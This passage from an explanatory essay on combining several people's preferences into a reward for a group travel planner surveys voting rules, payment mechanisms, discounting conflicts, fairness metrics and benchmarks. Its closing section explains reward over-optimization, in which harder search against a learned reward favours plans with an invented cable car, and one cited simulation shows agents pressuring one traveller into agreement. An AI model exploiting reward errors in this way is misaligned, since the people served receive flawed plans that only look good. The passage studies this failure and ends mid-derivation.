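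The guarantee requires that the planner can vary each feature independently, but on a real trip the famous sights are seldom quiet. The loss from using the median shrinks only as the number of people grows, which doesn't help a group of three. The median can also ignore the person with the most at stake. If the traveller who cannot hike gives hiking a weight of −10 and the other two give it +1, the average is −2.67 but the median is +1, so the planner chooses the mountain.

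Park and colleagues instead use payments to encourage honesty. Each person reports how likely she would be to choose each answer, for example 70 per cent for one and 30 per cent for another, and incurs a cost that depends on the reports. They assume each person wants the combined opinion to be close to her own and the cost to be low. They set the costs so that she does best by telling the truth, and under this model the combined opinion also maximizes the group's welfare.

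Payment schemes often build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for the losses they cause others. In Du's table, with one unit of money per point, C has the highest total and Other pays 3, because Other's presence reduces You's points from 4 to 1. If You falsely reports 10 for D, D wins and You gains 3 points but must pay 5 for Other's loss, so lying leaves You worse off.

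Setting the same price per point for everyone already compares satisfaction across people, and it favours people who have more money. Other's payment of 3 also can't go to You, because You could then report 5 for D and collect 4 while C still won. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and they probably would be for friends planning a weekend.

### Language models in place of residents

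Some planners avoid dishonest reports by not asking the people affected. In *Intelli-Planner*, Yong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a system to assign uses such as parks, offices and schools to vacant plots in districts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. The language model GPT-3.5 plays a resident, a property developer and the city government. In each role, it rates the plan from "poor" to "very good" and gives reasons, and the software averages the three ratings.

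That average is one of five equally weighted parts of the reward, alongside formulas for services, ecology, the economy and equity, so each role counts for one fifteenth of the total. But the prompt for the government also includes the question of whether the plan takes residents' and developers' interests into account. The government's rating therefore partly aggregates the other two, with weights that nobody specified.

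In Beijing, the finished plan scored 0.74 for satisfaction, compared with 0.51 for the existing layout and 0.67 for an earlier reinforcement learning method. Part of the gain may arise because GPT-3.5 scored a plan it had helped shape by setting the planning targets and recommending land uses during training.

Yong and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings with people's on 50 samples. The model's ratings exactly matched those of ordinary residents in 86 per cent of cases and those of planning experts in 84 per cent. This is encouraging but limited evidence. They describe asking people whether they endorsed the model's reasoning, and people may accept a rating they would not have given themselves if it comes with a plausible explanation. The residents came from "diverse backgrounds", not necessarily from the three districts, and the check included no property developers or officials.

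Using one model for every role makes the ratings consistent, because the same rater applies the same four labels throughout. But a resident's "good" and a property developer's "good" may still stand for different levels of satisfaction. The opportunity to manipulate the result also moves from the residents to whoever writes their profiles.

### What would settle the question

Experiments could partly test whether ratings are comparable. Researchers could ask real travellers to rate several plans, then measure what each would give up to avoid the plans they like least, such as hours of extra travel, the right to choose the next trip, or a share of their income. For You and Other, these measures would need to agree only on whether one of You's points is worth more or less than 5/3 of one of Other's. If the measures usually agreed, adding suitably scaled scores would have much better support.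 If they often disagreed, a developer would have good reason to prefer ballots, or the Nash product where the group has an obvious fallback.

Researchers could measure how much people exaggerate by telling some randomly chosen groups that their ratings will determine the plan, telling the others that they won't, and comparing the two sets of ratings. Residents who oppose a new development might exaggerate a great deal, while friends may exaggerate so little that the median rule and payments do more harm than good.

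The most useful test of simulated residents would have people from the district rate the plans before seeing any of the model's ratings or reasons. The test should concentrate on plans that divide the real residents, and check whether the simulated residents disagree about the same things and choose the same plan. A high average match between the two sets of ratings wouldn't be enough, because most ratings may concern features that nobody disputes.

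## Whether one reward can serve several people over time

Even if everyone's scores are comparable and honestly reported, a rule that works for one choice can fail over a sequence of choices. People may care about the future to different degrees or expect different things to happen, and who should benefit tomorrow may depend on who benefited today.

### Different attitudes to the future

Reinforcement learning usually handles delay with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits. With a factor of 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth 0.9 points today, and a point the day after is worth 0.81.

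Pitis shows what can go wrong when discount factors differ. Every day, an agent chooses between work and play. A day of play pays 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. A day of work pays 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. The two objectives could just as well belong to two people who share an assistant. Adding their values, as Harsanyi's theorem recommends, gives these totals:

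| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, so work is slightly better. But the next day, play is worth 0.5 again, so the agent postpones work for another day. It plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

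Pitis proves that choosing different weights doesn't solve the general problem. His theorem places four conditions on the group's preferences between policies:

- They meet the axioms of expected utility theory.
- They are dynamically consistent, so the group's preference today about what to do tomorrow is still its preference when tomorrow comes.
- If every person is indifferent between two policies, so is the group.
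- The rule works for every combination of individual preferences, and each person's preferences can affect the result.

Each person's preferences meet the first two conditions. No group preference can meet all four conditions if there are at least three policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

Suppose two plans for tomorrow differ only for the first person, by one point. By Harsanyi's theorem, that point is worth her weight times her discount factor to the group today. By dynamic consistency, it is worth her weight times the group's discount factor. Her discount factor must therefore equal the group's, and by the same argument, so must the second person's. If everyone discounts equally, the conflict disappears and an ordinary Markovian reward, which depends only on the present state and action, is enough. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" discount factor that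 a developer could apply to everyone, but leaves the question open.

His own remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. On the second day of the example, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned and never goes back to playing. The software has to store only one extra number per objective, not the whole history. When the discount factors are constant, as here, that number depends only on how much time has passed.

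This makes the agent consistent by applying the first day's preferences to all later days. If one person wanted play and another wanted work, the impatient person's weight would fall to about 0.3 per cent of the other's after ten days. She may not mind on the first day, because she cares little about the tenth, but when the tenth day comes she will care about it as much as she once cared about the first.

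Pitis considers this a strong argument against full consistency over long periods and suggests two compromises. The developer can reset the weights every *N* steps, so the agent in the example plays once every *N* steps. Or the weights can move part of the way back towards their starting values at each step, which Pitis calls historical discounting. He tests the second method on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With 95 per cent of the old weights carried over at each step, the agent plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.163, close to the maximum of 3.200. However, somebody has to choose the 95 per cent figure, because the theorem doesn't determine it.

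This matters little for a weekend trip, since few travellers care far less about Sunday than about Saturday. It matters more for an assistant that helps a household choose between a holiday this year and a new kitchen in five years.

### When people expect different things to happen

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what a shared agent should do when people's beliefs differ. They look for policies that are Pareto-optimal when each person judges by her own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights *w*ⱼ, the agent always maximizes a weighted sum of people's expected satisfaction in which

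weight of person *j* now = *w*ⱼ × probability that *j*'s beliefs gave to everything observed so far

The agent also uses each person's own beliefs to calculate how satisfied that person can expect to be. Someone whose predictions come true therefore gains weight relative to someone whose predictions fail. If everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

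Their example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. Suppose they agree in advance that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from splitting it equally.

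With equal starting weights, the formula produces this agreement. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, while sharing it scores 10. Fixed weights can't produce this agreement. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot shares the cake whatever its colour, and outside that range the same person always gets all of it. Critch and Russell show that weights of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where two options tie, can't produce it either.

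Critch (2017) named the approach in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, then built a small agent of this kind. It moved around a simulated frozen lake on behalf of two people who wanted it to reach different goals. The first believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one move in five would slip. When no moves slipped, the agent first headed for the second person's goal. After eight moves, the second person's weight relative to the first's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and the agent turned towards the first person's goal. On a slippery lake, a single slip reduced the first person's weight to zero, because she had considered slips impossible.

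Desai and colleagues also estimated how much future reward the losing person would expect over time. Her expectation dropped sharply once the agent began acting against her interests, and they note that people in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

Pitis has a different objection, that the result can be worse for the group when the agent knows more than the people it serves. In the cake example, sharing produces 40 points in total and the bet produces 30. Alice and Bob together expect 54 points from the bet, more than any division of the cake can provide. A robot that already knew the cake was red would be carrying out an agreement that Bob accepted only because he was wrong. As with the boat trip, Pitis would rather use one set of probabilities for everyone.

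Which side is right depends on what the agreement is for. Critch and Russell consider parties such as rival countries, which might build separate AI systems if a shared one looked unattractive. Each party will join only if it expects, by its own beliefs, to benefit. Friends planning a weekend will probably travel together anyway, and they can settle most factual disagreements by checking the forecast. The formula also has an unpleasant side effect for them, because the weight applies to everything a person wants. If the traveller who cannot hike is wrong about the weather, the planner also gives less weight to her need to avoid stairs.

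### Taking turns

Suppose a trip lasts two days, and each day can serve only one of two travellers, giving that traveller 1 point and the other 0. If the developer applies the max-min rule to each day separately, the reward is 0 on both days whatever the planner does, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Adding the two travellers' scores each day doesn't help, because the sum is always 1. But if the developer applies max-min to each traveller's total for the whole trip, taking turns scores 1 and serving the same traveller twice scores 0.

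Many reinforcement learning algorithms can't easily use a reward of this kind. They rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a plan into today's reward and the value of what follows. The minimum doesn't split this way. If two people's scores are (1, 0) today and (0, 1) later, the minimum is 0 each time but 1 for the total. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that nonlinear rules in general break the additivity that the equation requires. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it is additive.

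Taking turns also requires the planner to know whose turn it is. A calendar is enough if the first day always goes as planned, but not if chance decides who enjoys it. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Chance gives one of *n* people a point, and the agent then picks one person to leave out while everyone else gets a point. An agent that remembers who has already benefited leaves that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 point and the geometric mean of the totals is 1. An agent without memory picks the right person only one time in *n*. Otherwise somebody gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0. The geometric mean therefore averages 1/*n*, which is 1/2 for two travellers and 1/8 for eight.

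Whether a plan looks fair can also depend on when the developer checks it. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in each of the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, so the plans look equally fair at the end, even though B waits two months for its first dose under the first plan. If the developer instead takes the smaller of the two countries' running totals at the end of each month and adds these up, the first plan scores 60,000 and the second 100,000.

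Alamdari and colleagues call the check at the end long-term fairness and the monthly check periodic fairness. A developer can also check at every step, or after some event, such as the delivery of each million doses. In each case the score depends on history, but the problem becomes Markovian again if the planner's description of the situation records the relevant history, such as how many doses each country has received. COVAX, the international programme that distributed COVID-19 vaccines, used records of past allocations when it calculated new ones.

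However, frequent fairness checks can rule out sensible plans. On the two-day trip, somebody has to go first, and a planner that had to be fair by Saturday evening couldn't allow that. The developer has to decide how long a person can reasonably wait for her turn, and that limit is part of the aggregation rule.

Taking turns also relies on a good day making up for a bad one. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study alternatives to summing one agent's rewards over time, such as taking the lowest reward or the average. They train agents on these by updating a few running statistics, such as the lowest reward so far. If each traveller judges the trip by her worst day, taking turns gives both of them 0, so the worse-off traveller does no better than if the plan served one traveller throughout. The traveller who cannot hike may judge a weekend this way if she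 spends one day at museums and the other alone at the hotel.

### The expected minimum and the minimum of expectations

When a policy involves chance, as with the earlier coin toss between two lopsided weekends, a developer can average before or after applying the max-min rule. Averaging first gives the minimum of expectations, and averaging afterwards gives the expected minimum. On the two-day trip, they come out as follows:

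| Policy | Possible totals | Minimum of expectations | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the same traveller twice | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss one coin for both days | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each day | (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take turns | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The minimum of expectations gives the last three policies the same score, even though tossing one coin always leaves somebody with nothing. Only the expected minimum favours taking turns. Fan and colleagues similarly use the expected geometric mean, not the geometric mean of expectations, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is fair on average but unfair in every episode. MaxMin-RLHF uses the minimum of expectations.

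*AETDICE* (2026), which deals with training on recorded data under nonlinear rules, calls the two versions the scalarized expected return (average first) and the expected scalarized return (apply the rule first). They are the same for a weighted sum but can lead to quite different policies for nonlinear rules. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that if the developer averages first, the best policy may be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for objectives measured as long-run averages and a rule that always responds to each of them, a mixture of at most as many non-random policies as there are objectives is enough.

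Applying the rule before averaging is harder to compute than averaging first. Fan and colleagues prove this for the geometric mean by turning a hard problem, dividing indivisible items among people, into a planning problem in which the agent sees one item at each step and decides who gets it. Unless many hard problems have fast solutions, no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best division in every case, so none can do so for planning either, even when chance plays no part. Averaging first has a fast algorithm for problems small enough to list every situation.

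Fan and colleagues therefore offer Welfare Q-Learning, a method that works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. It estimates each person's future reward separately and records what each person has received so far. At each step, it adds the two together for each person and picks the action whose totals have the highest welfare. After a first day worth (1, 0), it compares totals of (2, 0) and (1, 1) and serves the other traveller.

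Welfare Q-Learning was tested in two small grid worlds, using the geometric mean of the rewards collected. In one, a taxi served several routes, each counted as a separate person, and in the other, an agent collected gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-Learning got the highest geometric mean in both. Weighted sums did worst in the taxi world because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. Switching at regular intervals between policies that each favoured one route did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning there. Switching did worse in the other world, where the agent passed up nearby resources that its current policy didn't favour. The same learned estimates also gave worse results when the agent ignored its record of past rewards, so the record itself helped.

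These worlds are small enough for the software to store an estimate for every situation and action, which is impossible for a language model. Learning also slowed as the number of people grew. The experiments support keeping a record of who has benefited, but they don't show how to train a travel planner.

### One trip or many

A planner that writes a complete itinerary avoids the problem with daily rewards. The developer can add up each traveller's satisfaction over the whole weekend, apply the max-min rule once and use the result as the reward for GRPO. GRPO needs only one score for each finished answer and doesn't use the Bellman equation. Taking turns then scores higher than serving the same traveller twice. The planner also needs no separate memory, since Saturday's plan is already in the text when it writes Sunday's.

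Chance can still make a plan look fairer than it is. Suppose two travellers plan to visit a mountain if it is dry and a museum if it rains, and there is a 50% chance of rain. One enjoys only the mountain and the other only the museum. A judge that estimates each traveller's average satisfaction and then takes the lower number would rate the plan as balanced, although one of the two will be disappointed in either weather. To get the expected minimum, the judge would have to find the lower satisfaction score separately for dry and wet weather and then average the two results.

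An assistant that serves the same group for months faces the daily problem again, but across trips instead of days. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. What it should buy this week depends partly on who got their favourite last week. As with the sea-view room, a reward that scores each shopping list separately can't take this into account.

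Including past satisfaction in the score can change which plan wins. Suppose earlier trips have given You a total of 8 points and Other 2, and the next trip offers the options in Du's table. On that trip alone, the max-min rule picks D (4, 4) over C (1, 9). Adding the earlier points gives totals of (12, 6) for D and (9, 11) for C, so C wins. With a plain sum, the earlier points don't change the ranking, because they add 10 to every plan's total.

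The developer would have to train the planner on such histories and put the record in the prompt, or the planner couldn't determine when C was the right answer. The developer would also have to decide how long a bad trip should count and what total a new member should start with. One option is historical discounting, which would make old trips count for gradually less. A traveller who enjoyed a trip would also have a reason to deny it, because a low total gives her priority on the next one.

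## How a reward can be tested when no label says which plan is right

Developers can use hidden preference tables to check whether a reward measures each person's satisfaction correctly, but not to check how much one person's satisfaction should count against another's. They can test that weighting indirectly by scoring plans on a constructed benchmark, comparing plans with what real groups chose, checking how stable a rule's results are, asking people whether the results are fair, or observing what happens as a planner optimizes the reward more strongly.

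### Tasks with hidden preferences

*GroupTravelBench*, on which Zheng and colleagues tested DecompR, covers 22 kinds of group with two to six members, from couples to three-generation families. Trips last two to seven days and visit one to three Chinese cities. Cheng and colleagues matched user profiles to roles such as "grandfather" and had a language model write the preference tables, supplying it with real attractions, restaurants and fares. Software then removed contradictions and made-up places from the tables. The average traveller has about 23 preferences.

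The planner starts with a short request and one opening message from each traveller, revealing one to three of that traveller's preferences. Another language model plays the travellers. They answer questions and object if a proposal violates a strong preference, but they don't volunteer anything else. The planner can ask a traveller to give something up, though some always refuse to give up a strong preference and nobody agrees more than twice. It can also split the party for an afternoon. The conversation ends when the planner writes an itinerary, so the travellers can't ask for changes.

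This is a good test of whether a planner finds out what people want. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the nine models tested, recorded 64 per cent of the preferences, and no other model recorded more than 31 per cent. A planner that missed a preference can't detect that it conflicts with somebody else's, which may be one reason the models seldom negotiated. In about two thirds of the tasks, no traveller agreed to a compromise.

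Nine further checks test whether a plan is feasible, for example whether every night has a hotel and every sight is open at the time of the visit. A plan has to pass all nine, and no more than 12 per cent of any model's plans did. Newer models may do better. The figure is also less alarming than it looks, because by far the most common fault is a missing journey within a city, such as the ride from a museum to a restaurant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out about 42,000 of these in 1,950 plans, or more than 20 per plan. Most travellers would take a taxi, although someone who can't walk far might be stranded.

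These faults do not lower the travellers' satisfaction scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest group utility, 10.47, although only 8 per cent of its plans were valid. Nearly all of its points must therefore have come from plans with at least one fault. A developer who used group utility as a reward would have to check feasibility separately.

A judge model also scores the conversation, including how well the planner handles conflicts. GPT-5.1 ranked second on these scores but only fifth on group utility, so a planner can mediate well and still produce a mediocre plan. The judge's scores are fairly close to people's: on a five-point scale, they differed from human annotators' scores by 0.77 points on average, while the annotators differed from their own median by 0.62.

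### The view of fairness inside the metrics

Group utility is based on the travellers' average score, so a point counts the same whoever receives it. But some travellers have more influence than others because they have more points to gain. A plan earns two points for each *must* it satisfies and loses none for those it doesn't. It loses two points for each *reject* it violates and earns none for those it respects. A traveller with ten *must* entries can gain 20 points from them, while a traveller whose table lists only things to avoid can never score above zero. The traveller who cannot hike could be close to the second case.

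The scale also limits how much any one failure can matter. The tables have no entry for an allergy, so a developer would have to record nuts as a food that the traveller refuses. A plan that serves them would then lose two points, which one visit to a must-see sight would cancel out.

The penalty for splitting up is another choice. Splitting the group in two for an afternoon takes one point off its total, the same as ignoring one traveller's mild dislike. That might suit six room-mates, but probably not a couple on a romantic weekend.

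Group fairness is the lowest score divided by the highest, times 100, so it depends on where the scale starts. Scores of 2 and 4 give a fairness of 50. Adding four points to each gives scores of 6 and 8 and raises the fairness to 75, although the gap is still two points. A two-point gap arguably matters less when both travellers are doing well, but fairness can also be low when a plan satisfies everything they asked for. If one traveller listed ten *must* entries and the other listed two, such a plan scores 20 and 4, and its fairness is only 20.

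Penalties can make a traveller's score negative, and Cheng and colleagues don't specify how the ratio should handle that. Scores of −2 and 4 give −50, which can still be read as very unfair. When both scores are negative, however, less equal scores get a higher ratio. Scores of −2 and −1 give 200, twice the value for perfect equality, and the worse pair of −6 and −1 gives 600. If the best-served traveller scores zero, the ratio is undefined. Plans that leave everyone below zero are probably rare on the benchmark, since the average scores are well above zero, but anyone who used the ratio as a reward would need a rule for them.

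Fairness falls from about 75 for groups of two to about 35 for groups of six. Cheng and colleagues conclude that coordination gets much harder as groups grow, but part of the fall occurs because the lowest and highest scores tend to be further apart in a larger group. If a planner favours nobody and each traveller's score varies independently around 8 with a standard deviation of 2, the lower of two scores averages 6.9 and the higher 9.1, a ratio of about 75%. With six travellers, the lowest averages 5.5 and the highest 10.5, a ratio of about 52%. On these assumptions, more than half of the fall would occur without any failure of coordination.

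No model scored above 55 for fairness, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a "shared inability" to distribute satisfaction equitably. But the benchmark's prompt explains the points system to the planner and instructs it to maximize the total across all travellers, so the low scores may only show that the models followed instructions. Running the same models with an instruction to raise the score of the least satisfied traveller would show how much of the unfairness they can avoid.

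The benchmark is a useful test of DecompR, but DecompR's gains could be partly due to its similarity to the benchmark. Some of the same researchers built both, and both check plans against lists of strict and softer requirements. The benchmark also can't show whether DecompR's unequal weights are right, because a plan that gives up some of the group's total for one traveller scores lower on group utility whether or not the sacrifice was justified.

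### When agreement hides dissatisfaction

Scoring plans against the tables as they stand after the discussion can reward a planner for wearing travellers down. Suppose a traveller refuses to visit a temple. A plan that includes the temple loses two points, but it loses none if the planner first talks her out of her objection. The higher score is reasonable if she has changed her mind, but not if she is only tired of arguing.

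In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) used simulated meetings to estimate how often this might happen. Three language-model agents, each playing a traveller, discussed a day trip and decided on proposed itineraries by majority vote. Each meeting ended when all three said in a row that they were satisfied. A judge model then rated each traveller's satisfaction with the final plan from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for 50 meetings at each level of conflict.

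| | Similar preferences | Partly conflicting | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Meetings that reached agreement | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.93 | 8.39 | 7.13 |
| Travellers with a rating of 4 or less | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

When preferences conflicted, nearly every meeting ended in agreement, but 17 of the 150 travellers were badly served. In one meeting, the other two agents repeatedly rejected proposals from an agent called Elena. One of them then urged her to finish, and she accepted an itinerary that later got a satisfaction rating of 3. When preferences conflicted at least partly, the agents also accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than from the first, perhaps because later speakers already knew what the others wanted.

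These percentages are a good reason to measure satisfaction separately from agreement, and to score a plan against the travellers' original preferences as well as the ones left after the discussion. They are not estimates for real groups, because language models may give in more or less easily than people do.

### Predicting what real groups chose

Records of past decisions can serve as an imperfect label. In *AgentGR*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that simulates a group's discussion and recommends items to it. They tested the system on two real datasets using the hit rate, which is how often the group's actual choice appears on a short list of recommendations, and a related measure that gives more credit when the choice is near the top. AgentGR beat earlier methods by at least 9.74 per cent on these measures.

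This shows that a system can predict what groups choose, but not that the groups choose well. The system tries to identify each group's leader, because leaders influence decisions. If the traveller who books the tickets always gets her way, a system can improve its predictions by always giving her what she wants.

### Choosing the most stable rule

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose choosing among aggregation rules without any label at all. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, starts with a list of acceptable rules and a set of people who have each ranked the same options:

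1. Assign each person at random to one of two panels.
2. Apply each rule to both panels separately and count the pairs of options that the panels rank in opposite orders. A pair that either panel leaves tied counts as half a disagreement.
3. Choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement over all possible divisions. In practice, the software estimates this average from a sample of them.

Part of the motivation comes from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two panels assess the same papers, and the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. Many people took this as a sign that the decisions were arbitrary. A reward learned from a few hundred annotators would be similarly arbitrary if another few hundred, recruited the same way, would have produced a different one.

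Stability is most informative when people's rankings are noisy estimates of one correct ranking. Berker and colleagues report that in such cases their method picks, where possible, the rule that best recovers the correct ranking. Their rule also did well in a 2024 competition that scored rules by how much utility they gave voters, where it scored 99.71 per cent of the total achieved by a method designed for that score.

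But a stable rule need not be fair. A rule that always returns the same ranking, whatever people want, is the most stable. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by allowing only those that treat all options alike and all people alike. Even with these conditions, the method is biased against rules that protect a few people.

Suppose 40 colleagues are choosing an outing. Thirty-eight rank the mountain first, the city second and the beach third. The other two cannot hike, so they rank the city first, the beach second and the mountain last. The Borda count puts the mountain first, and it would almost certainly do so on both panels however the colleagues were divided. Another rule ranks the options by how few people put them last, so it puts the city first, because nobody ranks the city last. But half the time, both people who cannot hike are on the same panel. Nobody on the other panel then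 ranks the mountain last, so the mountain and the city tie there. This rule's average disagreement is about 0.25, while the Borda count's is almost zero. The method therefore selects the Borda count, and the group goes to the mountain.

A rule that protects a small minority must let a few ballots change the result, and a random panel may not include those ballots. A developer can leave rules that ignore minorities off the list, but then the list, not the stability test, protects the minority.

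The method is also of little use with only three friends. Dividing three people at random leaves one panel empty a quarter of the time, and otherwise compares one person with the other two. If the photographer is on one panel and the sightseer on the other, the results differ because the two want different things. Rewording a plan to see whether a judge model changes its score has a similar limitation, since a judge can give the same score both times and still favour the same people.

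### Asking people whether a result is fair

Asking people comes closer to what a developer wants to know. In experiments that the computer scientist Judith Masthoff published in 2004, participants saw how each member of a small group had rated some television programmes, then chose what the group should watch. The participants cared about fairness and about not making anyone miserable.

In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) asked 284 people to judge restaurant recommendations for invented groups of five. The participants saw each member's ratings of ten restaurants and the one restaurant recommended. They then rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the recommendation was fair to everyone, that the members would be satisfied and that the members would agree on it. There were four types of group: everyone had similar tastes, everyone had different tastes,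 one person differed from the rest, or there were two camps.

Each participant judged four recommendations, one for a group of each shape, all from the same method. About 40 people judged each of the seven methods. Six methods were fixed rules. In the seventh, a language model trained on people's ratings from an earlier study predicted how people would judge each rule's recommendation, and the software used the rule predicted to be judged best. The table shows the average ratings.

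| Method | Fair | Satisfied | Would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model picks a rule for each group | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members choose in turn | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Highest total | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Max-min | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most ratings above a threshold | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Highest single rating | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

These differences are small. Fairness ratings for any one method had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the best and worst fixed rules were only 0.41 apart. The highest-total and max-min rules, which rank Du's options C and D differently, were 0.03 apart. The choice of method had no statistically significant effect on perceived fairness (*p* = 0.068, against the study's threshold of 0.017). This may be partly because different rules often recommend the same restaurant.

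The shape of the group mattered much more, and it changed how people judged the methods. In groups with two camps, for example, people found the language model's choices significantly fairer than those of the highest total. This is reasonable evidence that no single rule suits every group, but much weaker evidence about which rule suits which shape, because that pattern comes from the language model's choices for just 16 groups. The model used the highest single rating only for groups with similar tastes, and a different rule for each of the four groups with two camps. When one person differed from the rest, it used the highest total twice and taking turns twice, but never max-min. A model trained on outsiders' opinions may therefore do little for a lone traveller with an unusual need.

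The language model's lead is modest too. Across all shapes, majority is the only fixed rule that Waterschoot and colleagues report it beating significantly on fairness. Taking turns scored slightly higher than the model on satisfaction.

Several features of the study limit what a travel planner's developer can learn from it. Each recommendation was the method's fourth choice, because the scenario assumed that the group had already visited the top three. Friends planning one weekend want the first choice. The participants were outsiders with nothing at stake. They may also have given a general impression instead of judging fairness separately, since ratings of fairness, satisfaction and agreement correlated at 0.71 to 0.83 in the earlier study that supplied the training data.

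People also endorse different rules depending on what they know about their own position. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues asked people to choose the principle that an AI assistant should follow when helping a group. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly off chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did know. Harsanyi's impartial observer doesn't know her position either, but she prefers the highest average. A developer therefore can't assume that real people would agree with her. She could still be right, because people may be more cautious than expected utility theory recommends.

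Endorsement can also be the goal of training. In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions would accept. Their system predicted how much each person would approve of a statement and combined the predictions into one score. How the system combines the predictions hardly matters if everybody approves of the same statement, but otherwise the developer again needs an aggregation rule, this time for people's approval.

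### Why accurate labels don't make a reward safe to search against

A reward can pass all of these tests on existing plans and still fail in training, because the planner writes new plans and favours those with the highest scores. Suppose one itinerary in 64 mentions a cable car that doesn't exist, and the reward gives these itineraries the highest score because the traveller who cannot hike appears to reach the summit. Suppose it ranks all other plans correctly. The reward is then right about at least 97 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, because about that many contain no such itinerary. But a planner that writes 64 itineraries and keeps the one with the highest score will choose one with the imaginary cable car more than 60 per cent of the time. GRPO would reinforce these itineraries and make them more common, while accuracy on the old pairs stayed at 97 per cent.

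*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. The planner starts from a policy that imitates earlier behaviour. At each step it creates 256 variations on the policy's next 20 actions, scores each with a reward learned from human comparisons, and averages them, weighting higher scores more heavily. It carries out the first action of that average and then starts again. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the planner favour the highest scores more strongly, so it optimizes the learned reward harder.

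In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of short clips without knowing the true rewards, and a reward model learned from these comparisons. The model was 97 per cent accurate on comparisons kept out of training. Because the task is simulated, Bakshi and Bose could also calculate the true return, the total reward the robot actually earned.

| Method | True return | Drawer opened |
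|---|---|---|
| Imitated policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |

Hard search with the learned reward cut the true return by 76 per cent compared with no search. The same search with the true reward did better than the imitated policy, so the learned reward caused the drop. Across the main tasks, harder search lowered the true return, even though accuracy on held-out labels ranged from 75 to 97 per cent.

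A short piece of algebra explains how errors in the reward do more damage as the search gets harder. Suppose the planner samples *N* plans and spreads its choice evenly over the *k* plans with the highest scores. Its apparent gain is the average score of those *k* plans minus the average score of all *N*, and its true gain is the same difference in true return. Then

difference between apparent and true gain ≤ σ × √(*N*/*k* − 1)

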